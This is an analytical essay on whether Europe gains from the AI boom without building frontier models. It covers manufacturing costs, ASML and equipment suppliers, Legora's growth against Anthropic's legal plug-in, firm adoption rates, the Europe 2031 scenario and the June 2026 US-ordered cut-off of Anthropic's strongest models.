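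The saving also depends on the price of AI models. If that price doubles and the manufacturer uses the models as much as before, its fees rise to €2 million and it saves only €1 million. If the price triples, the saving disappears. If it quadruples, the manufacturer pays €11 million in total, more than it paid before it adopted AI.

Competition limits how far AI companies can raise prices, since a manufacturer can switch to another AI model or return to its old software. Returning works only while the old supplier is still in business and the manufacturer's staff still know how to use the software.

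The manufacturer may not keep the €2 million. If its competitors make the same saving, they can cut prices to win orders, and it will probably have to cut its own. Its customers then get most of the benefit, and many of an exporter's customers are outside Europe.

### Suppliers to the AI boom

Some European companies gain from AI more directly, by selling equipment to those who build it. The best example is ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Next Web's *Europe missed the AI labs but is winning the toolshed* calls ASML's machines the only way to make the most advanced AI chips. Part of what an American company spends on training a model therefore ends up in the Netherlands.

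ASML's results fit the claim that such machines are scarce. ASML (2026) reported second-quarter sales of €9.3 billion and a gross margin of 54%, which means it kept 54 cents of each euro of sales after production costs. Third-quarter sales reached a record of about €11.7 billion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). The company plans to raise capacity for its main line of extreme-ultraviolet machines by 30% in 2027, from around 65 a year to about 85, but it warned in October that supply would still not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

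ASML buys its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, according to the Centre for European Reform. Other European suppliers have profited from the construction of data centres. In May, Reuters' *Europe's AI stocks shine through gloom of Iran war* (2026) reported on two groups of shares that the research firm TS Lombard follows. The first, made up of companies in the chip supply chain, including ASML, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, had risen roughly 20% since the start of April. The second, which includes the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric and the Italian cable maker Prysmian, had risen around 22%. Together the two groups accounted for more than two thirds of the gains in European shares over about six weeks.

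These gains are large but concentrated. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Soumaya Keynes argued that the boom was visible in European economic data on close inspection. Dutch machinery output in September was 43% higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML. But the Dutch bank ING treated the Netherlands as an exception in a Europe that had struggled to benefit from the technology boom, according to *ASML puts the Netherlands ahead in Europe's tech race, ING says* (IO+, 2026).

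ASML's customers are also outside Europe. In September, the company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026 and called on the EU to help create demand (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). Its exports still bring Europe wages, profits and tax revenue, but they do not give Europe new chip factories, and they depend on spending decisions by companies outside Europe.

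That dependence puts Langr's second and third points in tension. If America is wasting money on computing power, ASML, Schneider and Prysmian owe part of their success to the waste. They are paid whether or not the buyer earns a return, so they could profit from a bad investment for several years. But a buyer who loses money on one data centre is less likely to order another. The Next Web similarly calls Europe's win "real but narrow", because demand for Europe's tools would slow along with the AI build-out.

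A European turbine or crane maker with no data-centre customers would avoid this problem, but it would also miss most of the boom and would have to rely on cheaper software making its machines more useful.

### AI in factories and laboratories

Another version of the argument depends less on American spending. *Europe's second chance on AI* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge, March 2026) predicts that the next round of AI innovation will happen more in robotics, manufacturing, materials, medicine and energy systems than in chatbots. It says Europe has three strengths in these fields: scientific talent, industrial know-how, and networks that connect companies, universities and public bodies across many sectors.

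They point out that EU manufacturing adds €2.5 trillion in value and has 219 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. Companies such as Siemens, Airbus and BASF also produce large amounts of factory and laboratory data, which could be used to train AI systems for industrial work. The EU's Horizon Europe programme is putting about €95 billion into joint research between 2021 and 2027, but that is less than €14 billion a year, spread over many fields besides AI.

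Their comparisons with the United States show both the strength in science and the main weakness, which is turning research into large companies.

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI research | 22% | 17% |
| New graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics each year | 2.2 million | 1.4 million |
| Share of world AI venture funding, 2024 | about 12% | about 74% |
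| AI venture investment, 2023 | $8 billion | roughly $68 billion |

It is unclear whether the figure for research measures citations or publications. Candelon and colleagues describe it as a share of citations, but another version of their article, INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe's Historic Second Chance*, gives the same percentages as shares of journal articles. A count of articles would show only how much researchers publish, not how much other researchers use their work. The EU also has about a third more people than the United States, which explains a good part of its lead in graduates.

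The three writers believe that European companies could win more than 25% of the world market for this next generation of AI, in line with Europe's contribution to research and industry, if Europe becomes much better at building companies. Their estimate depends heavily on that condition. Europe already produces over a fifth of AI research by their measure but attracts about an eighth of the venture funding, so its strength in research has not brought a matching share of business so far.

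Those who make this case have two reasons to expect a change. A start-up that makes AI for factories can find customers and eventual buyers among hundreds of European industrial companies, so it doesn't have to rely on a sale to one of a few American technology giants. Europe has also invested less money in today's large models, so its researchers and founders are freer to try other approaches. The first reason seems stronger, since any start-up needs customers.

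All three writers have an interest in the outcome. Candelon is a partner at the private equity firm Seven2, and Evgeniou and Ramge co-founded eurx.ai, an initiative for European AI start-ups. Jensen Huang also has an interest, because his company Nvidia sells the chips that robots and AI systems run on. At Davos in January, he called robotics a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for Europe, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), and urged European countries to combine it with their manufacturing skills.

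Siemens, for example, is developing an "Industrial Foundation Model" that learns from engineering and manufacturing data, whereas chatbots learn mostly from text. In *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026), Peter Koerte, who runs the company's Smart Infrastructure division, says the model could shorten engineering work by up to 40%. The model is unfinished, so this saving is still only a hope. Siemens plans to invest more than €1 billion in industrial AI over three years.

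Koerte acknowledged that manufacturers such as BMW will not put their data on the internet. Siemens offers them access to its model, and the right to request new uses, in return for their data. The manufacturers keep ownership of the data, and Siemens may use it only for training. If enough manufacturers accept, Siemens will have training material that an American AI company cannot collect from the web.

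### Whether American and Chinese factories gain as much

American and Chinese manufacturers can buy cheap software too. If costs fall by the same amount in the United States, China and Europe, European manufacturers gain no advantage over these competitors.

Proponents can answer that Europe's position as a buyer still matters. American and European factories would both save money on software, but American software companies would lose more revenue than European ones. This answer is sound on software prices, but it is weaker if the money moves from American software companies to American AI companies, because Europe would then have a new bill to pay, like the manufacturer in the example.

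Another answer is that industrial AI is difficult to install. All About Industries' *Why Europe could still win the next phase of AI* argues that a company cannot run an autonomous factory or an energy grid with an API key, the code that lets a program use a model over the internet. Engineers have to build the system into industrial processes, which keeps out newcomers. Koerte likewise said that manufacturers trust Siemens because of decades-old relationships.

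This protects Siemens in factories it already supplies, but it would protect a Chinese supplier in Chinese factories just as well, and China has a far larger home market than any single European country. Koerte told Forsdick that the United States and China get a "massive advantage" from the size of their domestic markets, while European companies have to deal with different languages and political systems. Siemens also relies on Nvidia to build its operating system for industrial AI, and it faces new American competition from Prometheus, a start-up founded by Jeff Bezos that helps engineers design and make products from computers to jet engines.

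Physical assets have also risen in value outside Europe. Analysts cited in Goldman Sachs' *HALO stocks in emerging markets could extend rally as heavy industries surge* found that asset-heavy companies in emerging markets were getting the same boost as similar ones in the United States, Europe and Japan. Europe's larger share of such companies may help its stock market as a whole, but it doesn't give an individual European manufacturer an edge over a Japanese one.

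### Machines that sell on their software

Manufacturers increasingly sell software and machines together, though the argument treats them as separate products. A modern machine tool needs control software, and its maker may earn money for years from monitoring, updates and repairs. Jaisson and colleagues observe that many traditional makers of capital goods have deliberately moved towards services over the past decade by including maintenance contracts in what they sell. If AI makes that software and expertise cheap, part of the manufacturer's profit is at risk too.

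Cheap software could also remove a European advantage. Suppose a German machine costs 20% more than a Chinese one and customers pay the difference because the German control software is better. Once the Chinese maker can use AI to write software of the same quality, the German company has to justify the higher price with the hardware alone.

Proponents reply that software tied to a machine is harder to replace than an office program. A lawyer can correct a bad draft from a contract tool, but a faulty control program can stop a production line or injure someone. Customers therefore want a supplier who understands the equipment and takes responsibility for it. Koerte said that customers can rely on Siemens if something breaks.

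ASML's second-quarter sales support the reply. They beat the company's own forecast mainly because of servicing and upgrades for machines that customers already owned. Few outsiders could do that work, since it requires access to the machine and detailed knowledge of how ASML built it. Makers of simpler equipment have much less protection, because independent engineers can repair their machines and programmers can replace the software.

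### Energy costs and Chinese competition

Expensive energy can cancel out what industry saves on software. If the manufacturer in the example spends €30 million a year on energy, a price rise of about 6.7% would cost it the entire €2 million it saves.

Such a rise became a real risk after the Iran war began on 28 February. By May, according to Reuters, the energy shock was slowing European growth, and euro zone economic activity was falling at its fastest rate in more than two and a half years. Investors had paused the trades they called "Make Europe Great Again".

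The war also affected HALO companies differently. Morningstar described it as an early blow to the HALO trade because higher oil prices hurt many asset-heavy businesses. Yet when Morningstar published its article, European energy shares were up 41% for the year, compared with 4% for mining shares. Oil producers earn more when a chemical plant pays more for fuel, so a rise in the average share price across oil producers and manufacturers can hide a loss for manufacturers.

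Seema Shah, chief global strategist at Principal Asset Management, told Reuters that the conflict had probably strengthened the case for investment in defence, energy security and AI infrastructure. Germany's €500 billion infrastructure fund should also bring orders to companies that make grid equipment and building materials. This spending helps those suppliers soon, but other manufacturers would get cheaper energy only after the new power plants and grids are working. Huang's optimism about European robotics also depended on Europe investing in energy.

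Chinese competition is harder to answer, because it affects the products the argument relies on most. Keynes listed it among Europe's main problems, alongside the energy shock. Candelon and colleagues think China may be an even bigger rival than the United States in physical AI, since it is investing in everything from chips to robots and its highly automated factories produce data on a large scale. They still believe Europe's range of industries and its research give it a good chance. All About Industries considers Europe's slowness the greatest danger, because Europe develops too many technologies that are then mass-produced elsewhere.

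The caption to Langr's article lists cranes, turbines and chip-making machines as things that AI does not make cheaper. ASML has no equal in the most advanced chip-making machines, and its customers are waiting for deliveries. Chinese companies, however, already build cranes and turbines and can expand production when demand rises. European crane and turbine makers may sell more as software gets cheaper, but they are much less likely to be able to raise prices.

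## The case that Europe gains by applying AI, not building the largest models

Most European companies make neither turbines nor chip-making machines, but nearly all of them could use AI. Some commentators therefore see Europe's opportunity in using models built elsewhere. One group expects profit to move from models to applications, where companies compete on how well they know hospitals, law firms or engineers. Another stresses the money Europe saves by staying out of the spending race. The two views often appear together, but Europe could save the money and still fail to build any successful products.

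### Why profit might move to applications

Calcara (2026) set out the first view in an April policy brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He writes that frontier models are improving in smaller steps while their costs rise, so a good model no longer guarantees a good business. AI companies now have to earn money from coding tools, agents and other products that customers use regularly.

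Calcara thinks Europe can compete for this business in fields where it has good data and where customers care about trust. His main example is healthcare, where a company building a diagnostic tool needs patient records that it can't collect from the public web. Europe's universal health systems hold rich records, and the EU designed the European Health Data Space as a common framework for using them across borders. Strict rules may help, since patients and hospitals have more reason to share data when they trust the safeguards. But an American company that met the same rules might get the same access. Europe would then have better hospitals, but it might not gain a large medical software industry.

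Models kept improving quickly after April, contrary to Calcara's premise that progress was slowing. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, wrote in October that a better and cheaper model had arrived every few months since 2023 (Junestrand (2026), in *We just raised another $550 million*).

The conclusion can hold without that premise, because an application company's profit depends more on competition between model makers than on the speed of progress. Suppose a law firm pays €100 for work done with an AI application, and the application company spends €40 on staff and support. The application company keeps €50 if several similar models compete and the model fee is €10, but only €15 if just one model is good enough and its maker charges €45.

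Nobody knew before the sell-off which of these markets would develop. In January, ING chief economist Blom (2026) asked in *Tough questions on AI dominated Davos* whether differences in quality would grow, whether customers would find it costly to switch, and whether the need for computing power and data would keep out new competitors. She reported an estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Chinese AI companies were only about six months behind. A gap that small would make it hard for American companies to charge very high prices for long.

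In March, Clif Marriott of Goldman Sachs said that European companies were arguably leading in AI applications, though he did not yet see a clear European winner in large language models. In Goldman Sachs' *Europe Has an Edge in Developing Applications for AI* (2026), he attributes their strength in applications to founders having to deal with several currencies, borders and sets of rules from the start. He believes this helped European fintech companies build software they could adapt to other countries.

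The same article counts 413 European start-ups worth at least $1 billion, more than three times as many as in 2016. That figure covers start-ups of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI applications, and a start-up can be worth $1 billion without making a profit. Goldman Sachs also has a commercial interest in the subject. Marriott said his team was raising a lot of private debt for companies that want to invest in AI, and he expected many mergers and acquisitions, which banks earn fees for arranging.

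Pierre Baqué, founder of Neural Concept, which makes AI for engineering teams, argues in *Why Europe's hidden AI advantage lies in the application layer* that money matters less in applications than in models. Engineers, doctors and lawyers need very different tools, he writes, so a rich company can't win the whole market simply by spending more. Europe also has experience with demanding technical software, through companies such as Dassault Systèmes and Siemens, and 30% more AI experts per head than the United States. Baqué sells the kind of product he recommends, and his claim about money is open to doubt because Legora, a leading European example of applied AI, raised $1.1 billion in two funding rounds between March and October.

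Such companies may have trouble growing at home. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in Geneva in August that European companies stay small because national markets and sources of finance remain separate (Lagarde, 2026, *Panel remarks about the European economy*). Fast-growing companies in the EU and San Francisco raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year those in the EU have raised about half as much. About 12% of these EU companies have moved their base outside the EU. Lagarde also said that others had captured most of the commercial gains from the first digital revolution and that Europe must not let this happen again with AI, but she did not argue that profit was moving from models to applications.

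### Legora and Anthropic's plug-in

Marriott wondered whether the makers of large models would "go vertical" by starting to sell products for particular professions. Anthropic had already done so with its legal plug-in, which the Law Gazette described as the first time a model maker had packaged complete workflows.

Anthropic probably released the plug-in because it expected to earn money from applications or to sell more of its models through them. That supports the case for applying AI, but if model makers can take this business themselves, Europe's sector knowledge is worth less. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) called the plug-in a warning to companies whose products were little more than a wrapper around someone else's model.

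Legora is a good test because it competes with the plug-in and has no general model of its own. It was founded in 2023 and built its first product with lawyers at the Nordic firm Mannheimer Swartling, in one of the firm's conference rooms. Junestrand says many people then thought a legal AI company had to train its own model. Legora couldn't afford to, and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on specialised material) did not seem to work at its scale when it tried.

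Legora chose instead to sell the software lawyers need around a model, which reads large sets of documents and handles security and privacy. It tests every new model before using it on customers' work and sends each task to the model that does it best. It trains models further only for narrow jobs that frontier models do badly. Claude is only one of the models it uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Legora raises $550M to fuel U.S. expansion of AI agents* (2026).

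| | Anthropic's legal plug-in at its release | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Made for Claude, though users can copy the prompts to other models | Several models, chosen by task |
| Setting up | The legal team writes its own playbook | Former lawyers employed by Legora help the customer |
| Price | Open-source files, used with a paid or other AI model | Depends on how much work the software does |
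| Main customers | In-house legal teams | Law firms and in-house legal teams |

Human help is a large part of what Legora sells. It employs more than 150 "legal engineers", former lawyers who work inside customers' teams. When a large American law firm needed the software to do a task it couldn't yet do, one of these engineers flew from New York to Stockholm and spent a week and a half with the programmers until it worked. A company that downloads a plug-in has to do most of this work itself.

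Investors kept backing Legora after the sell-off. On 10 March, five weeks after the heaviest selling, it announced that it had raised $550 million, well above the $400 million under discussion in February. Junestrand dismissed the threat from Anthropic in an interview for Legal IT Insider's *Legora raises $550m Series D at $5.55bn valuation* (2026). He said that customers want someone to maintain a solution to their problems, and that better models only improve the software built around them.

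Legora then grew quickly. *Legaltech Legora raises $550M Series D at $5.55B valuation* (Tech.eu, 2026) gives its customer numbers for March, and *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the October figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in the round | $550 million | $550 million |
| Valuation | $5.55 billion | $8.8 billion |
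| Customers | more than 800 | more than 2,400 |
| Countries or other markets | 50 | more than 80 |
| Employees | 400 | more than 1,000 |

By October, Legora's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million, doubling from $100 million in less than six months. That is around $1,400 a year for each of its 140,000 users. Customers can download Anthropic's legal prompts for free, so they seem to be paying Legora for considerably more than prompts.

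Anthropic's plug-in did not stop Legora, a specialist, from growing, but these figures do not show that Legora makes a profit. It has to pay its model suppliers and legal engineers out of its revenue. Its valuation is about 44 times that revenue, so investors are paying mainly for future growth. Customers have so far paid much more to Anthropic, the model maker, whose yearly revenue in February was already about 70 times what Legora reached eight months later.

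Anthropic also kept expanding. In May it released 12 more legal plug-ins and more than 20 connectors to programs that lawyers use, according to LawSites' *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026). The company said lawyers had become the most engaged Claude Cowork users of any office profession. Legora, its rival Harvey, and the publishers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis took part in the launch. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World* noted that the London-founded law firm Freshfields had gone "all-in with Claude".

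Analysts disagreed about where this would lead. In February, before the May expansion, Audet, Wicks and Friedmann of the research firm Gartner expected companies' legal departments to keep needing specialist products (*Anthropic’s Claude Cowork Continues to Complement, Not Displace, Legal-Specific AI Applications*, 2026). In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, DeFelice, a consultant at Harbor, called the overlap between Anthropic's features and those of legal AI companies "obvious" and suspected that this was only a first step.

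Junestrand's claim that better models only help Legora is therefore too simple. A better model makes Legora's software more capable, but it may also do work that customers used to need Legora for. If Claude can eventually read a huge set of contracts reliably without extra software, one of Legora's advantages shrinks. Legora's knowledge of how a particular firm works, and the firm's trust in it, would probably last longer. Legora can also move work to another supplier if Anthropic raises its prices, which a product built on Claude alone can't do.

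Europe gets only part of the benefit from Legora's success. The United States is now Legora's largest market, so Sweden gains a valuable export. But the American investment firm Atreides led the October round, and other American investors joined, so much of any future profit will leave Europe. Lagarde says European companies have trouble raising money for growth at home, and Legora found that money in America.

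### What Europe saves by not building

In *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype*, Hullin and Schwab (2026), who work on European policy at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argue that Europe's greatest risk is copying the AI bubble late and on terms set by others. They say Europe should set clear priorities instead of subsidising scale and speed, and are less interested in who wins the market for applications.

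In September, a council of 14 that included the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published a strategy for Europe. The council put the cost of catching up with the best AI models at about €800 billion in the first three years (Nič, 2026, *Evropa a špičková AI*). That is nearly €1,800 for each of the EU's 450 million people, and a 9% return on it would take €72 billion of profit a year.

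As a latecomer, Europe would also be buying AI hardware at a bad time. Calcara reports that South Korean makers of the memory chips used for AI had already sold their production for the next two to three years. Europe would have to outbid companies that already had customers and working models. If the boom ended soon afterwards, Europe would own data centres that had just lost much of their value.

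Blom thought Europe's position as a buyer was relatively comfortable for similar reasons. Its economy depends less on building data centres, and it can gain from AI without paying monopoly prices as long as the model makers keep competing. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, goes further and calls for a "marathon" towards the best use of AI instead of a sprint towards the most powerful model. Caudron advises companies on strategy, so he stands to gain if they take this advice. Useful and powerful models also overlap more than he suggests. Legora, whose business depends on choosing useful models, mostly chooses frontier ones.

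The Czech economist Tomáš Sedláček is calm about Europe's position for a different reason. In *V závodě o AI jsme pozadu za Amerikou i Čínou* (2026), he asks whether readers remember which country invented electricity or the internet, and whether that country made much money from it. He thinks the answer hardly matters in the long run, because everyone has both today.

Sedláček is right that inventions spread well beyond the country where they began, but the internet is a poor example of one that earned its home country little. Langr's figures show that American companies built most of the valuable internet businesses. The same could happen with AI, as Lagarde fears.

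Whether it pays to wait depends on what a company or country is waiting for. Suppose an AI system costs €1 million to install, that cost falls by 30% a year, and the system would earn its owner €200,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the owner should wait as long as another year's delay would cut the installation cost by more than the €200,000 in lost earnings.

| Start of | Cost of installing | Saved by waiting another year | Earnings lost by waiting | Better choice |
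|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 | Wait |
| Year 2 | €700,000 | €210,000 | €200,000 | Wait |
| Year 3 | €490,000 | €147,000 | €200,000 | Install |

Waiting two years saves €510,000 and costs €400,000, so the owner gains €110,000. But if the company also loses more than €100,000 of profit to faster rivals each year it waits, it should install the system at once.

Now suppose that the company can buy a finished tool for €50,000 that brings in the same €200,000 a year. Waiting a year saves only €15,000. So it can make sense for Europe to let others build expensive models while its own companies start using them quickly. The savings that Hullin and Schwab hope for are mostly on building models. A European company that also delays using AI saves little and may lose customers.

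By not training the largest models, Europe also gives up benefits that are not in the table. Engineers who train large models learn skills that are useful for building the next generation of models, and a country without such engineers is in a weaker position when it negotiates prices for foreign models or loses access to them.

Staying out of the race to build the largest models spared European companies the doubts about capital spending that hurt Amazon and Oracle in the February sell-off. But RELX and Wolters Kluwer still fell more than most American technology companies because investors feared that AI would work well enough to threaten their businesses, and Europe can't avoid that risk by building fewer data centres. Europe would also be exposed if the spending turned out to be a mistake. *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) warns that the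 rest of the world could suffer more than the United States if the bubble burst. The ten largest American companies all work in AI, so anyone who holds a fund of large American shares is heavily invested in the boom.

### How many European firms use AI

Europe can gain from applying AI only if its companies use it. Calcara reports that roughly 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 7% or 8% in 2021. At that pace, about three percentage points a year, half of all EU firms would be using AI by around 2035, although new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate.

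AI adoption varies widely by country and company size. Denmark, Finland and Sweden lead, while many Eastern European countries are well behind. Calcara gives no separate figure for Czechia. More than half of large companies use AI, but a much smaller share of small and medium-sized ones do. Since nearly all European firms are small or medium-sized, the rate among them must be a little below the overall 20%.

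Many firms that count as AI users do little with it. They mostly use it to analyse text or to generate text, images and sound for marketing, sales and administration. Calcara says that a large majority of European companies are experimenting with AI but few have brought it into their core operations. He calls this "pilot purgatory". European workers also use AI tools much less often than American workers do.

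There are signs that this will change. Lagarde cited a survey from December 2025 in which euro area firms expected to devote around 9% of their total investment to AI over the following year, though some may have spent less. She also cited research in which firms raised their own expected AI investment rate by about 0.6 points when they believed that the share of their domestic competitors investing in AI had risen by one percentage point. The effect largely stops at national borders, so an Austrian company would react to its Austrian competitors but hardly at all to German ones, even though both sell in the single market.

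That finding helps explain the gap between countries, because firms feel more pressure to invest in AI where many others already do. Lagarde wants to remove barriers inside the EU so that firms that are slow to invest feel pressure from faster ones abroad. One proposal is "EU Inc.", an optional legal form that would let a company incorporate once and operate across the EU under a single set of rules. It would mainly help young companies, and Lagarde acknowledged that it would solve only part of the problem.

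### Whether AI has made European firms more productive

National statistics do not yet show a clear gain from AI. In April, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said that AI's economic effect was still far less visible in aggregate figures than its abilities were in everyday use (Nagel, 2026). He saw a precedent in the early spread of electricity.

Output per hour grew by more than 2% in the United States in 2025 but barely rose in the euro area and Britain, according to IPE's investment briefing *AI in Europe*. That gap does not measure the effect of AI, because the economies also differ in energy costs, investment and many other ways, and Europe had slower productivity growth than America long before companies began to use chatbots. Comparing European firms that use AI with those that don't would also mislead, because well-run firms are both more productive and more likely to try new technology.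 Researchers have to compare firms that were similar before some of them adopted AI, or find another way to separate the effect of AI from that of good management.

The gain from applying AI could be real but hard to see. Suppose that firms using AI employ 40% of all workers, and that AI cuts the time needed for a tenth of their work by a quarter. The economy then saves 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1%, of its working time. Spread over several years, this saving would be hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. If the same firms used AI for four tenths of their work, the saving would be 4%. Moving AI from marketing into core operations could therefore matter as much as persuading more firms to try it.

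Some of the gain may show up as lower prices. Lawyers told Blom that AI now did much of their tedious searching and copying, and that clients were asking for lower fees as a result. A law firm that does the same work in less time and cuts its fees to match may report no increase in revenue per hour, though its clients are better off. Blom suggested that economists might see the effect in inflation before productivity.

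Yıldırım (2026) used an international trade model to simulate AI raising productivity faster in some countries than in others. A country can benefit from foreign progress because its imports become cheaper, which supports the view that Europe does not have to build everything itself. But if the country's own firms are slow to adopt AI, they risk becoming less competitive in the industries that AI affects most. For example, a European accounting firm could pay less for its software and still lose clients to a foreign competitor that used AI better.

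## The case that Europe is badly placed

The hopes for European industry and for applied AI depend on European companies being able to keep buying the best AI models from abroad. Pessimists doubt that they can, and think Europe would struggle to replace those models if it lost access to them.

*Europe cannot avoid an AI reckoning* (Korea Times, 2026), a commentary written in Bratislava, appeared on 12 February, while the sell-off was still spreading. It argues that Europe is handicapped in three things AI depends on: the industrial capacity to build quickly, computing power (data centres and chips), and a single market in which companies can grow large. It does not consider the sudden arrival of foreign models Europe's biggest challenge. It describes the problem as urgent because American policy was shifting from "managing China" to "outpacing everyone". For example, a new 25% tariff on some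 advanced AI chips was meant to draw chip production to the United States.

The handicaps make each other worse. A data centre needs permits and a grid connection, and chips lose value while either is delayed. AI model makers also need large sales to pay for computing power, but sales grow slowly in a divided market. Nič reports that European model makers earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

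Europe is furthest behind in computing power. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) counts only AI capacity, while *Europe's AI Problem Is Familiar, Here's What They Should Do About It* (Cahalane) counts all data centres. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives shares of the world total.

| Measure | United States | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, February 2026 | 20.3 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts | Juijn and colleagues |
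| All data centres | 50 gigawatts | about 15 gigawatts | Cahalane |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | about 75% | 5% (EU only) | *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* |

The United States has about three times as much data-centre capacity as Europe, but about 13 times as much AI capacity. Europe can therefore run ordinary business software far more easily than it can train or run large models. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February, Cahalane wanted Europe to invite the company to move there. But he estimated that Anthropic would need two gigawatts at once, more than all the AI capacity Juijn and colleagues count in Europe.

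### The Europe 2031 scenario

*Europe 2031* is a scenario, meaning a story about one possible future. Its invented main characters are Caroline Dubois, a French official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco. The early chapters follow real events, and the later ones are fiction.

The story begins in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap and capable model. Dubois's colleagues conclude that Europe can succeed without enormous data centres. The following month the Commission announces a €200 billion investment fund, but much of it is relabelled existing funding or depends on contributions from industry. American technology companies meanwhile plan to spend more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025 alone.

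Talk of a bubble then makes delay look sensible. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints the public in August 2025, the sceptics in Brussels feel vindicated. They take less notice a few months later, when AI agents start to write most of the code at companies like Vogt's. The American labs use the same agents to develop their next models, so being ahead helps them get further ahead. Commission officials, who have to regulate the most advanced models, mostly can't use them at work.

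According to Caudron's summary, Europe is poor and powerless by 2031, and the EU is close to breaking up. Juijn and colleagues warn that Europe would no longer be able to pay for its welfare systems or defend its values.

The early part of this story is persuasive because it shows how reasonable people could make a serious mistake. Doubts about AI spending were sensible in 2025, and there were still good arguments for them in February 2026. But officials who treated those doubts as proof that AI itself would disappoint had no reason to prepare for it to succeed.

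The later part needs much stronger assumptions. American companies must keep their lead and most of the profit, and Europe must fail to respond for five years. A scenario can show that these events are compatible, but not how likely they are. Caudron rejects the claim that another power could use AI to dominate Europe, arguing that no superpower could do so without bringing down the world order it also depends on. His argument applies best to an extreme attack. A government can withhold a product for a few weeks with much less harm to itself, and the United States did so the day after *Europe 2031* came out.

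### The June cut-off

European access to Anthropic's strongest models had been uncertain since April. That month Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities, only to selected American partners so that they could prepare defences against it. Nič reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before it received even a promise of access.

On Friday 12 June the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all users, including American customers, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

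The European Commission replied on Sunday. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". He said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, and that the Commission was studying the practical consequences for European users.

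Washington's motives remain disputed. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) presents the order as possibly part of a quarrel between the Trump administration and Anthropic, while Anthropic describes it as a misunderstanding about a narrow technical vulnerability. In Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong*, one of the *Europe 2031* writers said both explanations were partly true. In this writer's view, the government wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson but also had a real concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. The *Europe 2031* scenario had included a restriction of this kind, though its writers had not expected one so soon.

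The motive made little difference to European customers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Janas adds in *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* that research labs, technology firms and some hospitals across Europe had spent the previous year testing American AI systems for their core operations.

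There is more evidence that companies reconsidered their dependence than that they ended it. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that customers now treated sovereignty as a question of keeping their business running. He has an interest in saying so, because he sells an alternative to American cloud services. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously before, and that companies had no replacement ready. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. Warner said most executives he spoke to still made the same choice.

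The United States had withdrawn the restriction by July, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The EU waited longer for access to Anthropic's strongest model. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access had come after three months.

### What a cut-off costs a user of AI

The June episode was short, but any company that plans to profit from a model built abroad now has to account for the risk of losing access to it. A manufacturer might save €2 million a year by replacing old software with AI tools. If it has cancelled its old licences and its staff no longer remember the old procedures, it might lose €100,000 on every working day without those tools. A cut-off of 20 working days would then cancel out a full year's savings.

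The company should probably still use AI. If a 20-day cut-off happens once every five years, it costs an average of €400,000 a year and leaves a gain of €1.6 million. But it should also consider a backup. Suppose a second system costs €150,000 a year to keep ready and prevents three quarters of the loss. The backup saves €1.5 million in each cut-off, so it pays for itself if cut-offs happen more than once every ten years.

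Before June, most executives would have put the risk far lower than that, which may explain why Warner found no alternatives ready. In April, CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) already described American export policy as unpredictable. It was unclear whether Washington used export controls mainly for security, revenue or industrial policy, and European leaders feared that a deal with China could change any part of American export policy.

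A European model that works as a backup for one company may fail if thousands of European firms switch to it at once, because its maker would need enough spare computing power to serve them all. That capacity would sit idle in normal years, so each firm has little reason to pay for it, which is one of the better arguments for public funding.

The June cut-off also did less competitive harm than a future one might, because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including American companies. If Anthropic could apply a future order to foreigners alone, a European law firm would be competing against American firms that still had the better tool.

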